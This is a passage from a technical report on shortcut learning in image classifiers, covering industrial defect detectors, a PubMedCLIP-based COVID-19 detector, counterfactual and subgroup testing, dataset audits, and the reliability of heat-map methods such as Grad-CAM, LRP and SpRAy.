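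Cleaner images can make the detector worse, as happened here, because removing noise lowers the scores. Suppose noise adds independent random variation with variance *n* to each pixel value, in both the new image and the normal ones. On average, the noise then adds 2*n* per pixel value to the squared distance between them. If only the new image is smoothed, the noise adds only *n*. Scores drop for good and defective parts alike, but the threshold stays the same, so more defective parts pass.

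The team repeated the test with PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector. It uses a pre-trained network to describe small patches of the image, compares them with stored patches from normal parts, and bases the image's score on the most unusual patch.

| Product | D2Neighbors, before | After | PatchCore, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Capsule | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
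| Pill | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Toothbrush | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Wood | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Average F1 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

PatchCore's average also fell, but toothbrushes account for about three quarters of the drop. The average loss for the other four products was only about 0.02. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that smoothing weakened the thin, bent bristles that count as defects in toothbrushes. If so, PatchCore lost some of the real evidence of defects, which is a different problem from relying on background noise.

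Two further results support the noise explanation for D2Neighbors. A version that adds up absolute differences instead of squares gives more weight to small differences spread across the image, and it did worse, falling from 0.93 to 0.74. When all images were blurred before training and testing, D2Neighbors scored 0.94 with the old resizing method and 0.93 with the new one, while PatchCore scored 0.97 and 0.96.

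D2Neighbors did slightly better on ordinary test data when blurring removed the high frequencies, so those frequencies had not been helping it find defects. This differs from ink on the skin, because a classifier that loses a useful shortcut should do worse on such data. Kauffmann and colleagues call the D2Neighbors case a Clever Hans effect, but trace it more to the detector's design than to a correlation in the data. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) discusses a closer match to a shortcut feature, in which classifiers depend heavily on a small set of frequencies to recognize a class.

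It is hard to say how often a real factory would suffer such a loss. The team tested only five of the 15 categories, chosen because D2Neighbors did well on them, and a factory that used the better resizing method from the start would not have this problem. Resetting the threshold after the change might also recover some of the missed defects, but the study does not report AUROC, which would have helped show whether it does.

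### Text labels in a medical encoder

The other half of the study concerns encoders that developers reuse. Training a large encoder takes a lot of data and computing power, so many developers download a finished one, often called a *foundation model*, and train only a small readout on top. One such encoder is PubMedCLIP, a version of OpenAI's CLIP that was further trained on radiology images and their captions. CLIP was originally trained to match images from the internet to their captions.

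Kauffmann and colleagues used PubMedCLIP to build a COVID-19 detector under conditions like those early in the pandemic. They combined 2,597 X-rays without COVID-19 from the NIH with 535 from a public collection on GitHub, of which 342 showed COVID-19 and 193 did not. On the test set, the detector's *balanced accuracy*, the average of its sensitivity and specificity, was 88.6%. It correctly classified every NIH image as negative, but its false-positive rate on the GitHub images was 40%.

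The test set had 70 images with COVID-19 and 70 without, but only 25 of those without it came from GitHub. The 40% rate therefore represents ten false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 59%. The test set's design matters more than its size, because a rule that ignored the lungs and labelled every GitHub image as COVID-19 would correctly classify all 70 COVID-19 images and all 45 NIH images, for a balanced accuracy of 82%. Much of the detector's 88.6% could therefore come from recognizing the source. The detector did learn something more, since its balanced accuracy on the GitHub images alone was 75.2%, compared with the 50% that the source-only rule would get.

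The researchers wanted to know whether the problem began in the encoder, before anyone trained a COVID-19 detector. An encoder has no diagnosis to explain, but it does represent some images as more alike than others. One can measure the similarity of two images by multiplying their activations, neuron by neuron, and adding up the results:

k(x, x′) = Σₘ Φₘ(x) Φₘ(x′)

Here Φₘ(x) is the activation of neuron *m* for image x. A method called BiLRP explains the similarity score between two images. For each neuron, it makes a heat map of each image, then multiplies the two maps so that every region of the first image is paired with every region of the second. Adding up these products over all neurons shows which pairs of regions made the images similar. The result is usually drawn as lines connecting the two images.

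For pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, the lines mostly connected text and similar markings instead of areas of the lungs. In a separate plot of the activations, the images clustered more by source than by disease. Heat maps of the finished detector also highlighted the markings. NIH images tended to have a marking in the upper right corner that counted as evidence against COVID-19. Healthy patients' images from GitHub lacked this marking, which may be why the detector often misclassified them.

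This account is plausible, but the team did not erase the text from the X-rays and measure the change. They ran that kind of test on ordinary photographs. In ImageNet, a large public image collection, many garbage truck pictures have a text logo in the lower left corner. A classifier built on CLIP identified eight kinds of truck with 85.0% accuracy. When the researchers added a similar logo to all 400 test images, accuracy fell to 80.5%, and 55% of the errors were trucks wrongly called garbage trucks. After they switched off the five filters in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text, accuracy was 85.2% on the original images and 85.0% with the logo. Switching off 20 filters lowered both figures to 81.2%, so the edit could also remove useful information. Together, the two tests are good evidence that CLIP relies on text, and they make the explanation for PubMedCLIP more believable.

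Two other encoders, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, largely ignored the logo, but in pictures of people holding fish they represented the person strongly and the fish weakly. Both had learned by matching different crops of the same photograph. The accuracy of a Barlow Twins classifier fell from 83.1% to 75.6% on fish photographs that included people, adjusted so that people were no longer a clue to the species. Its accuracy was 81.1% on photographs without people, so the people seem to have been the problem. SimCLR's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6%, but it was about as low (78.4%) without people, so its drop is weaker evidence that people were the problem.

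### How one encoder can affect many products

The detector in the COVID-19 experiment was a linear classifier, and its score can be written in terms of the same similarities that BiLRP explains:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + θ

The detector compares a new X-ray with each training image xᵢ, weights the similarities by αᵢ and adds a constant. If the encoder represents two X-rays as similar because of their text, any detector of this kind built on it would use that similarity, including one for fractures or tumours.

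Not every product will necessarily have the same fault. A readout is likely to learn to use text only if text predicts the label in its own training data, as it did for garbage trucks. A developer with well-balanced data might get a good classifier from an encoder that represents text strongly. A weakly represented feature is harder to work around, because even good training data won't let a readout recover information that the encoder has discarded.

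A repair to the encoder can also spread to the models built on it. Kauffmann and colleagues argue for fixing the encoder rather than correcting each product separately, which means repeating the work for every new task. They also note that a known flaw may persist for a long time because retraining a foundation model is expensive. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute where several of the researchers work, warns that a flaw in a foundation model could spread to all specialized models built on it. The experiments support the idea that flaws spread this way, but the team built the affected classifiers themselves and did not trace a flaw into commercial products.

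### Welds, wafers and the thin public record

The case closest to a working factory comes from Faurecia, a car-parts supplier. *Deep Learning Model Explainability for Inspection Accuracy Improvement in the Automotive Industry* (El Houd, El Hachem and Painvin, 2021) describes a network that checks welds on exhaust systems. The network classified a defective weld as good, and the heat map showed that it had focused on the wrong region. The evidence is again a single image, with no test of whether changing that region would change the classification.

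To fix this, they measured how much of each heat map was red, meaning highly important, and gave that number to a second classifier along with the network's scores. Accuracy rose above the company's target of 97% for all four welds, including one that had started at 57.5%. But the number measures only the size of the red area, so a network that relies on a bolt beside the weld could get the same value as one that relies on the weld. The higher accuracy therefore does not show that the network now uses the right evidence.

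A more systematic experiment comes from semiconductor manufacturing. A wafer is a disc of silicon that holds many chips, and a wafer map shows which of them failed. Engineers classify the pattern of failures, such as a scratch or a ring around the edge, to help find the faulty step in production. In *Hidden Clues in WM-811K*, Tolani (2026) trained networks on 25,513 maps from a widely used public dataset, with eight types of defect. One version of the maps left out every failure and showed only where the chips were.

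The network trained on these blank maps had an F1 score of 0.38, averaged over the eight defect types, although the maps should have contained no information about the type. Guessing would give about 0.13, and the full maps gave 0.86. For rings around the edge, the blank maps alone gave 0.90. Tolani suggests that some chip layouts may be more prone to certain defects, so the layout could help the network predict the defect type.

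A network could therefore use the layout as a shortcut, but the experiment does not show that a network trained on full maps does so. Tolani trained a separate network for each version of the maps, so the experiment has the same limitation as the brain-scan study. One could test reliance on the layout directly by placing the same pattern of failures on a different layout and checking whether a trained network changes its answer.

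These cases provide much weaker evidence than the medical ones. Researchers showed that adding ink to a mole or pasting a patch beside it changed a network's diagnosis, but the industrial cases include no comparable experiment with an ID tag or a weld. Published cases for steel surfaces and circuit boards are even harder to find. The best-supported explanation is that few people have looked. According to El Houd and colleagues, Faurecia had judged its inspection systems solely by their accuracy. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) find that most industrial papers display heat maps without checking whether the highlighted pixels affect the output.

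The shortage of defects probably contributes too. The test batch with the tagged insulator had only 49 images, too few to compare damaged and healthy shells with and without tags. Companies may also keep failures secret, or their controlled cameras and lighting may leave fewer artifacts for a network to exploit. Both explanations are plausible, but none of these studies provides evidence for either.

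## Behavioral testing: altered images, subgroups, outside data and dataset audits

To measure reliance directly, an auditor compares a model's output on an image with its output on the same image after a single change. If f(x) is the model's score for image x, the average change over n images is

Δ = (1/n) Σᵢ [ f(xᵢ with the artifact) − f(xᵢ without it) ]

Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, define what it means for a model not to rely on an attribute A at all. They call the model *counterfactually invariant* to A if, for any two values a and a′,

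E[ f(X) | do(A = a), Z = z ] = E[ f(X) | do(A = a′), Z = z ]

Here E is an average, and Z stands for everything else in the image. The notation do(A = a) means setting the attribute to a, rather than selecting images that already have that value. The difference matters because patients with a chest drain differ from other patients in many ways, while drawing a drain into one patient's X-ray should change only the drain.

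### Pasting and cropping

Suppose an auditor pastes an ink mark into 200 images of benign lesions, and the number that the classifier labels malignant rises from 20 to 70. The false-positive rate has then risen from 10% to 35%. The auditor can also count the switches in each direction. The increase of 50 might consist of 54 images that switched to "malignant" and 4 that switched to "benign". A mark with no systematic effect would cause about as many switches one way as the other, so a split of 54 to 4 is very unlikely to be chance.

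The rise may still have little to do with ink, because a pasted object has unnatural edges and lighting, and a network may respond erratically to any such object. One control is to paste in something equally unnatural that had no link to either diagnosis in training, such as a green mark of the same shape. If the green mark produces 30 false positives, pasting alone accounts for about 10 of the 50 extra ones, and the ink for about 40. This subtraction assumes that the two effects add up, which may not be true of a neural network.

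Nauta and colleagues had this problem with their coloured patches, and Winkler and colleagues avoided it by photographing real ink on skin. Cropping also avoids it, but works only if the artifact lies away from the lesion.

The auditor must already suspect a specific feature to know what to paste or crop, but these tests don't need outside data or access to the network's internals. If the rise is clearly larger than the control's, the model relies on the mark in images like the ones tested. Finding no change is weaker evidence. The model might respond to a circle of ink but not to the dot that the auditor pasted, or the lesions might be so obviously benign that no mark could push them over the threshold. Comparing scores as well as labels helps with the second problem.

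### Comparing subgroups

An auditor who cannot alter an artifact convincingly can sort existing images by label and by whether they contain the artifact, then compare the classifier's sensitivity and specificity with and without it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for chest drains. Editing cannot distort the result, but someone has to record which images contain the artifact.

The weakness of comparing groups is that they contain different patients. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, point out that a gap between groups can have other causes. For example, if pacemakers and text markers often appear in the same X-rays, we can't tell from the scores which of them the model uses. Removing the coloured patches closed less than half of the gap in specificity. A conditional independence test, which checks whether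 outputs vary with the artifact among images with the same label, has the same limitation.

Finding no gap between subgroups doesn't rule out a shortcut either. A classifier that relies on ink could have the same specificity on marked and unmarked moles if the marked ones were otherwise easier to classify. The most informative subgroup is also often very small, so estimates for it are imprecise. If a test set has ten melanomas without ink and the classifier detects eight, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 44% to 97%.

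### Testing on outside data

In *external validation*, the auditor tests the model on images from a hospital or factory that supplied none of the training data. The auditor needs labels for these images but does not have to suspect a particular shortcut beforehand, so the test can expose a problem nobody had thought of.

*Parkinson's Classification and the Hidden Traps of Multi-Site Data*, from the University of Michigan data science institute MIDAS, describes such a case. Matthias Wilms and colleagues trained a network to recognize Parkinson's disease in brain MRI scans, eventually using more than 1,800 scans from 40 centres. It was about 80% accurate, and clinicians approved of its heat maps, which highlighted regions the disease is known to affect. When the team left one site out of the training data, accuracy at that site dropped.

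*There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* (Boland, Goatman and colleagues, 2024) describes shortcut learning as one of several possible causes of such a drop. Wilms's team looked for the cause by freezing the encoder and training a new readout to identify the scanner. The new readout was about as accurate at this as the original had been at classifying Parkinson's disease. *Identifying Biases in a Multicenter MRI Database for Parkinson's Disease Classification* describes the same procedure.

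The test in the MIDAS account shows only that the scanner was *decodable*, which means a simple classifier could identify it from the model's activations. This doesn't establish the account's conclusion that the model had learned the scanner instead of the disease, because the diagnosis may not have depended on the scanner.

A model whose score holds steady on outside data may still rely on a shortcut. The outside data may contain the same shortcut, or the patients may be easier to classify, which can hide the drop in performance from losing it. Outside data are most informative when the suspected correlation is absent or reversed, but choosing such data requires testers to already suspect a particular shortcut.

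### Generated counterfactual images

Removing a pacemaker and its wires from an X-ray by hand is much harder than pasting a coloured patch into a photograph, but an image generator can attempt it. The result is a *counterfactual image*, which shows how a real image might have looked if one thing had been different.

Weng and colleagues use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images step by step. They add noise to an X-ray, then let the model remove it while a separate pacemaker classifier steers the result towards "no pacemaker". In the later steps, an automatically computed mask keeps the original pixels outside the edited area.

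To validate the method, they trained networks on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the diseased images had a certain artifact. At 50%, the artifact was unrelated to the disease. They then added the artifact to test images that lacked it, removed it from those that had it, and recorded the average absolute change in score.

| Artifact and diagnosis | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
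| Chest drain, pneumothorax | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Ruler, malignant lesion | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The change grew with the correlation in all three cases, as expected. The last column is not zero, even though those networks had no correlation to learn. For pacemakers, the average signed change at 50% was close to zero, so the 0.12 consists mostly of increases and decreases that cancel out. These may be side effects of the editing. An auditor who measured 0.12 in a product with unknown training data could not infer that it relied on pacemakers.

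Testing only the removal of a feature can miss most of its effect. In the 100% condition, adding a chest drain raised the score by 0.22 on average, while removing one lowered it by only 0.04.

Generators can also change properties that affect the whole image. Patients who are too ill to stand often have their chest X-rays taken from front to back instead of back to front, which changes how the whole chest looks. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) trained ten classifiers to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on data with an increasingly strong link between the disease and the view. Switching the view with a generator changed 11% of predictions when the training data had no such link and 47% when the link was strongest. The AUROC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten classifiers,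 so it would not have exposed the problem.

The main risk is that the generator changes more than the auditor intended. It learns from the same kind of data as the classifier, so it may learn that front-to-back images tend to show effusion and add fluid when it changes the view. Xing and colleagues checked their edits with separate classifiers. After one version of the generator changed the view, the effusion classifier gave the original answer for only 73% of images. Some of the other 27% may be that classifier's mistakes, but if the edit added or removed fluid, a diagnostic model would be right to change its prediction. Edits can also fail, which makes a model appear less reliant on the edited feature than it is. In another dataset, attempts to add or remove a medical device succeeded in 73% of cases.

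An edited image can look realistic even if the edit changed more than intended. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator that adds a disease named in a text prompt to a real chest X-ray. A radiologist and a radiology resident judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. When the generator added one disease, four existing models also gave higher scores for others, which Cooke and colleagues interpret as shortcut learning. But the two readers also saw an enlarged heart in at least 35% of the images for every prompt that specified something else, and in 92% of those for fluid in the lungs, so a model that gives these images a higher score for an enlarged heart may be correct rather than relying on a shortcut.

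### Removing the hospital from a brain scan classifier

The scanner problem in the Parkinson's study is hard to test with edited images, because a scanner leaves traces throughout the scan. In *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis*, Vigneshwaran, Stanley, Wilms and colleagues (2026) edited the activations instead. They used MRI scans of 426 people with Parkinson's disease and 409 healthy people from nine sites, and trained a classifier that reached an AUROC of 0.74.

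They then trained a causal generative model, which represents how attributes such as site and sex influence the activations, and used it to estimate what the activations in the classifier's second-to-last layer would have been without the site's influence. The AUROC fell to 0.65. Doing the same for sex changed the AUROC by only 0.004. They concluded that the classifier used the site as a shortcut but did not use sex.

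Since guessing gives 0.5, the site accounted for more than a third of the classifier's advantage over guessing. This is much better evidence than showing that the site is decodable, because it measures the effect on the diagnosis. The result still depends on the procedure removing only the site's influence. If some sites recruited patients with more advanced disease, the signs of disease would also differ between sites, and the procedure might remove some of those signs too.

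The result for sex is less conclusive than it looks, because removing sex could improve the ranking of some patients and worsen that of others without changing the AUROC much. The method requires access to activations and a record of each patient's site and sex, so it combines behavioral testing with internal inspection.

### Counterfactuals read by physicians

Auditors can also use a generator when they don't suspect a particular feature. They use it to alter images so that the classifier's output changes, then look at what it altered. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues did this for five skin classifiers, two of them from smartphone apps, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the final version in 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*.

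The team trained generators to make two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier would label benign and one it would label malignant. Comparing two generated images guards against quirks that the generator adds to every image. Two dermatologists independently examined the pairs, thousands of pairs in all, in random order and without knowing which version was which. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words.

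The most common difference was the darkness of the lesion, which dermatologists consider too. But the pairs also differed in hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and how pink that skin looked. For one classifier, the dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness in 42% of the pairs of magnified images. In *More than skin deep* (2024), a University of Washington Allen School article about the research, DeGrave explains that pinkness could come from the lighting or the camera's colour balance.

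Colour is easy to change without a generator, so the researchers used it to check their method. They shifted the colours of 20,260 skin images and recorded each classifier's scores. Making the images pinker lowered one classifier's malignancy scores by as much as 0.17 and raised another's. The directions matched what the dermatologists had seen in the generated pairs. This confirms that the classifiers rely on colour. The researchers did no equivalent check for hair or skin texture, so the evidence for those depends on the generator.

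DeGrave and colleagues also found that the surrounding skin was often darker in the malignant versions, but they could not tell whether this reflected skin tone or lighting. How often a difference appears is only a rough guide to how much the classifier relies on it, because some changes may be easier for the generator to make than others. The method can also miss features that are rare in the images, such as patches, and anything dermatologists cannot see or describe. It also requires a working copy of the model, which several developers refused to provide.

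### Varying how strongly a model encodes an attribute

Brown and colleagues test for shortcuts based on attributes such as age by changing the model instead of the image. Their method, ShorT ("shortcut testing"), adds a second readout that predicts the patient's age from the same activations as the diagnosis. During training, this readout's errors also adjust the encoder. Multiplying these adjustments by a positive number makes the encoder represent age more strongly, while a negative number has the opposite effect. The team trained 125 networks, using 25 multipliers with five random starting points each.

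They then measured how accurately a new readout could predict age from each network's frozen encoder. A larger error meant that the encoder held less information about age. They also measured unfairness by how steeply the sensitivity and false-positive rate changed with age. If the model uses age as a shortcut, networks that encode less of it should be fairer, which gives a negative rank correlation (ρ) between age error and unfairness.

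The team tried this on classifiers for pleural effusion, using chest X-rays in which patients with the condition were about three years older on average than those without it. They also made a biased version of the training data, with an age gap of about 11 years, and a balanced version with almost no gap.

| Training data | ρ | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Biased | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
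| Balanced | 0.116 | 0.22 |

The method gave the expected pattern. The experiment also showed that measuring how much age information a network holds isn't enough. Among networks that could predict age to within about nine years, performance varied by 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data and by 47% after training on biased data.

The negative result for acne, mentioned at the start of this report, is less secure. Its correlation of −0.177 (p = 0.07) was only slightly weaker than the −0.224 that the team counted as a shortcut for effusion, although only the effusion result had a p-value below the usual 0.05 cutoff. A weak age shortcut for acne therefore remains possible. Brown and colleagues note that their method tests whether a shortcut is present, not how strong it is.

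ShorT requires a record of the attribute and the ability to retrain the model many times, so it suits developers better than outside auditors. A positive result shows that unfairness in this training setup depends on how strongly the network encodes the attribute. The method can miss a shortcut that harms all groups equally, because it measures only differences between groups.

### Auditing the dataset before training

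Developers can look for likely shortcuts before they train a model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this called G-AUDIT. The team came from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, and *npj Digital Medicine* has published the work, according to ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI*.

G-AUDIT gives each recorded attribute two scores. *Utility* measures how much the attribute A reveals about the label Y:

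utility = MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

MI stands for mutual information. H(Y) is the *entropy* of the label, a measure of uncertainty equal to −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y). H(Y | A) is the average uncertainty that remains after learning the attribute A. In the ink example from the first section, half the lesions were melanomas, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Knowing whether a lesion has ink reduces the uncertainty to about 0.60 bits, so the utility of ink is about 0.40. Drenkow and colleagues also adjust the scores for chance and for the number of categories.

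*Detectability* measures how well a network can read the attribute from the image. The auditor trains a network to predict A, then compares its predictions Â with the true values:

detectability = MI(A; Â)

Cross-validation ensures that each prediction is for an image the network did not train on. If an attribute is related to the disease, a network might predict the attribute by recognizing the disease. So when the disease affects the image's appearance, the auditor trains separate networks on the malignant and benign images.

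An attribute needs both utility and detectability to be a likely shortcut. *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier version of the method, tested the two measures on skin images with planted artifacts whose utility and detectability the researchers controlled. Drenkow and colleagues then applied G-AUDIT to the ISIC 2019 collection of 25,331 skin images, leaving out those with missing information.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
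|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The original height of an image can be a clue to cancer, probably because height, like width and year, indicates which camera or clinic produced the image. Traces of the source evidently remained after the team resized every image to the same dimensions. Skin colour was fairly detectable but had no utility, so a network would gain little from using it as a shortcut in these data. The network could still work less well on some skin colours.

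A utility of 0.05 is hard to interpret by itself. To express it as a loss of performance, the team planted an easily detectable artifact with a chosen utility, trained a classifier, and tested it on images where the artifact's link to the label was reversed. When the artifact's utility matched those of the top three attributes, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because real attributes are harder to detect and their correlations with the label rarely reverse completely.

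A high score on both measures means a model might rely on the attribute, but it doesn't prove that one does, since no diagnostic model has been tested. The attribute may also be legitimate evidence, and a medical expert has to judge whether it is. A low score is reassuring only about that attribute on its own, because two attributes that predict the label poorly separately can sometimes predict it well together.

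The audit's biggest limitation is that it can test only attributes the dataset records. The seven attributes in the table don't include ink, rulers or coloured patches, so the audit could not have flagged these, the best-documented shortcuts in skin images. Drenkow and colleagues write that their procedure would automatically help detect problems such as chest drains, but it could do so only if someone had already recorded which patients had a drain. In the pneumothorax data, nobody had recorded this until a radiologist went through the images.

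## Heat maps and the tests they have passed and failed

A heat map shows how much each region of an image contributed to the network's output. Unlike a dataset audit, it does not require anyone to have recorded the artifact, so an auditor might notice an ink mark or text label that nobody had suspected. Researchers have tested this by planting shortcuts in training images and checking whether the maps reveal them.

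### How Grad-CAM computes a map

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of the most widely used heat-map methods. The method applies to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a *feature map*, a grid of activations showing where in the image the filter responded. Grad-CAM normally uses the last layer of feature maps, which respond to complex patterns and still show roughly where those patterns are.

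The auditor runs an image through the network and chooses a class, such as "malignant", with score y. The software then computes the gradient of y for every activation in the layer, meaning how much the score would change if that activation rose slightly. Averaging the gradients over all Z positions in feature map k gives that map a single weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here Aₖ(i, j) is the activation of feature map k at position (i, j). The heat map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

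L(i, j) = max( 0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j) )

Suppose one filter responds to the lesion with an activation of 5 and has a weight of 0.2, while another responds to ink with an activation of 4 and has a weight of 0.5. The heat map then has a value of 1 at the lesion and 2 at the ink. If the ink filter's weight were −0.5, the value at the ink would be −2, which Grad-CAM would replace with zero.

Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because these probably belong to other classes. The choice of class therefore matters in an audit. The coloured patches in skin images were evidence for "benign", so a map for "malignant" could leave them blank.

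The maps are also coarse. For the VGG16 network, the map is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which the software enlarges to the size of the image. Each cell then covers 16 by 16 pixels, so a small tag may blur into its surroundings.

### How relevance propagation computes a map

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the score itself among the pixels. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, describe the procedure. It starts at the output, where the relevance equals the score, and works backwards one layer at a time. Each neuron j passes its relevance Rⱼ to the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions:

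Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( zᵢⱼ / Σₕ zₕⱼ ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, which typically depends on the activation of i and the strength of the connection. The sum in the denominator runs over all the neurons h that feed into j. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and received contributions of 3 and 1, it passes back 4.5 and 1.5. The total stays the same at each step, so the relevances of all the pixels add up to the original score:

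Σₚ Rₚ = f(x)

If the pixels of a text tag have a total relevance of 4 out of a score of 6, the map attributes two thirds of the score to the tag. Erasing the tag would not necessarily lower the score by 4, because a neural network is not a simple sum of its inputs and may respond to whatever replaces the tag. An auditor can use the map to decide what to test, but still has to change the image to measure how much the classifier relies on the tag.

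### Between output testing and internal inspection

Both methods require access to the network's internals, so an auditor who can only submit images and read the labels cannot use them. Despite using those internals, the methods produce heat maps that show only which pixels contributed to the label, not which features in those pixels mattered. A map that highlights a mole could look the same whether the network responded to the mole's border, its colour or the lighting.

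Other heat-map methods, such as LIME and SHAP, need only the model's outputs. They hide groups of neighbouring pixels in many combinations and estimate each group's effect from the changes in the score. These methods are closer to behavioral testing, although a network may respond oddly to an image with pieces missing.

### The horse photographs and Spectral Relevance Analysis

The best-known success of heat maps involves PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a neural network with an older kind of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which summarize the statistics of small image patches. Both were trained to recognize the objects in the photographs, and both were accurate on horses. LRP maps for the neural network highlighted the horse and rider, but those for the Fisher vector classifier highlighted the lower left corner, where about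 a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag.

The team then cut the tag out of the images, which greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's horse score but barely affected the neural network's. When they pasted the tag into a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". These edits showed that the classifier relied on the tag, which the researchers had found using the heat maps.

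Someone had to look at individual maps to find this, which is impractical for a large dataset, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). It computes an LRP map for every image of a class, shrinks the maps to a common size and shape, and groups similar ones by spectral clustering, which links each map to those most like it and separates groups with few links between them. A large gap between successive eigenvalues from the clustering suggests that the groups are distinct. A person then inspects the groups and decides whether each represents a valid way to recognize the class. SpRAy looks for recurring patterns, unlike the insulator study's automated screening, which looked for single unusual maps.

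For horses, SpRAy found four groups. One centred on the horse and rider, and another on hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two centred on the source tag, one in portrait photographs and one in landscape photographs.

The split shows why SpRAy works best when an artifact recurs in the same place. SpRAy compares heat maps position by position, and resizing portrait and landscape maps to match can change the same tag's position or shape. A ruler that lies at a different angle in every skin image might not form a group. Clustering relevance at a network's inner layers, a form of internal inspection, can reduce this dependence on position.

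The team already knew about the horse tag, so finding it again was a fairly easy test. SpRAy's result for aeroplanes is more impressive. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the edges. The padding on aeroplane photographs was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Manual inspection of heat maps for all 20 classes had missed this. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

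SpRAy has done less well under harder conditions. Delzer and Bender used it to sort images by whether they contained an artifact, in datasets where very few images broke the link between artifact and label. It struggled with complex features and severe imbalance. This is a serious limitation, because an auditor needs those few images to see what the network does when the artifact and the label disagree.

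*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) addresses shortcuts whose position varies from image to image. It divides each image into meaningful segments and summarizes the heat maps by segment instead of by position. This works only if the segmentation software separates the artifact from the rest of the image. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tried several segmentation algorithms for a related purpose. The algorithms isolated a planted hospital tag in only 25% of the images and were ineffective for stripes and background blur. Newer segmentation software may do better.

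### Can people find a shortcut they were not told about?

That was a side experiment. Adebayo and colleagues mainly asked whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what the shortcut is. They used hand X-rays for estimating bone age, knee X-rays for grading arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they planted a tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class.

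They then added the artifact to test images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the artifact if more than 85% of these images switched to the artifact's class, and as clean if, for every artifact and class, fewer than 10% switched. This behavioral test gave them a known answer to compare with the heat maps.

The team tested four gradient-based heat-map methods. They scored how closely each map of a tagged image matched an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. A useful method should score high for a network that relies on the tag and low for a clean one.

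| Method | Hand: relies on tag | Hand: clean | Knee: relies on tag | Knee: clean | Dogs: relies on tag | Dogs: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

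The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it. For dogs, the input gradient even matched the ideal map slightly better for the clean network. An auditor who saw a bright tag on one of these maps could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network relied on it.

In all three datasets, guided backpropagation scored highest for the networks that relied on the tag, but also for the clean ones. This may be because the method highlights prominent details regardless of how the network uses them, as an earlier result from Selvaraju and colleagues suggests. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, its maps for the two animals were almost identical.

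Blur was harder to detect. The similarity to the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.35 across the three datasets, even for networks that relied on the blur. These figures are uncertain, because another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays.

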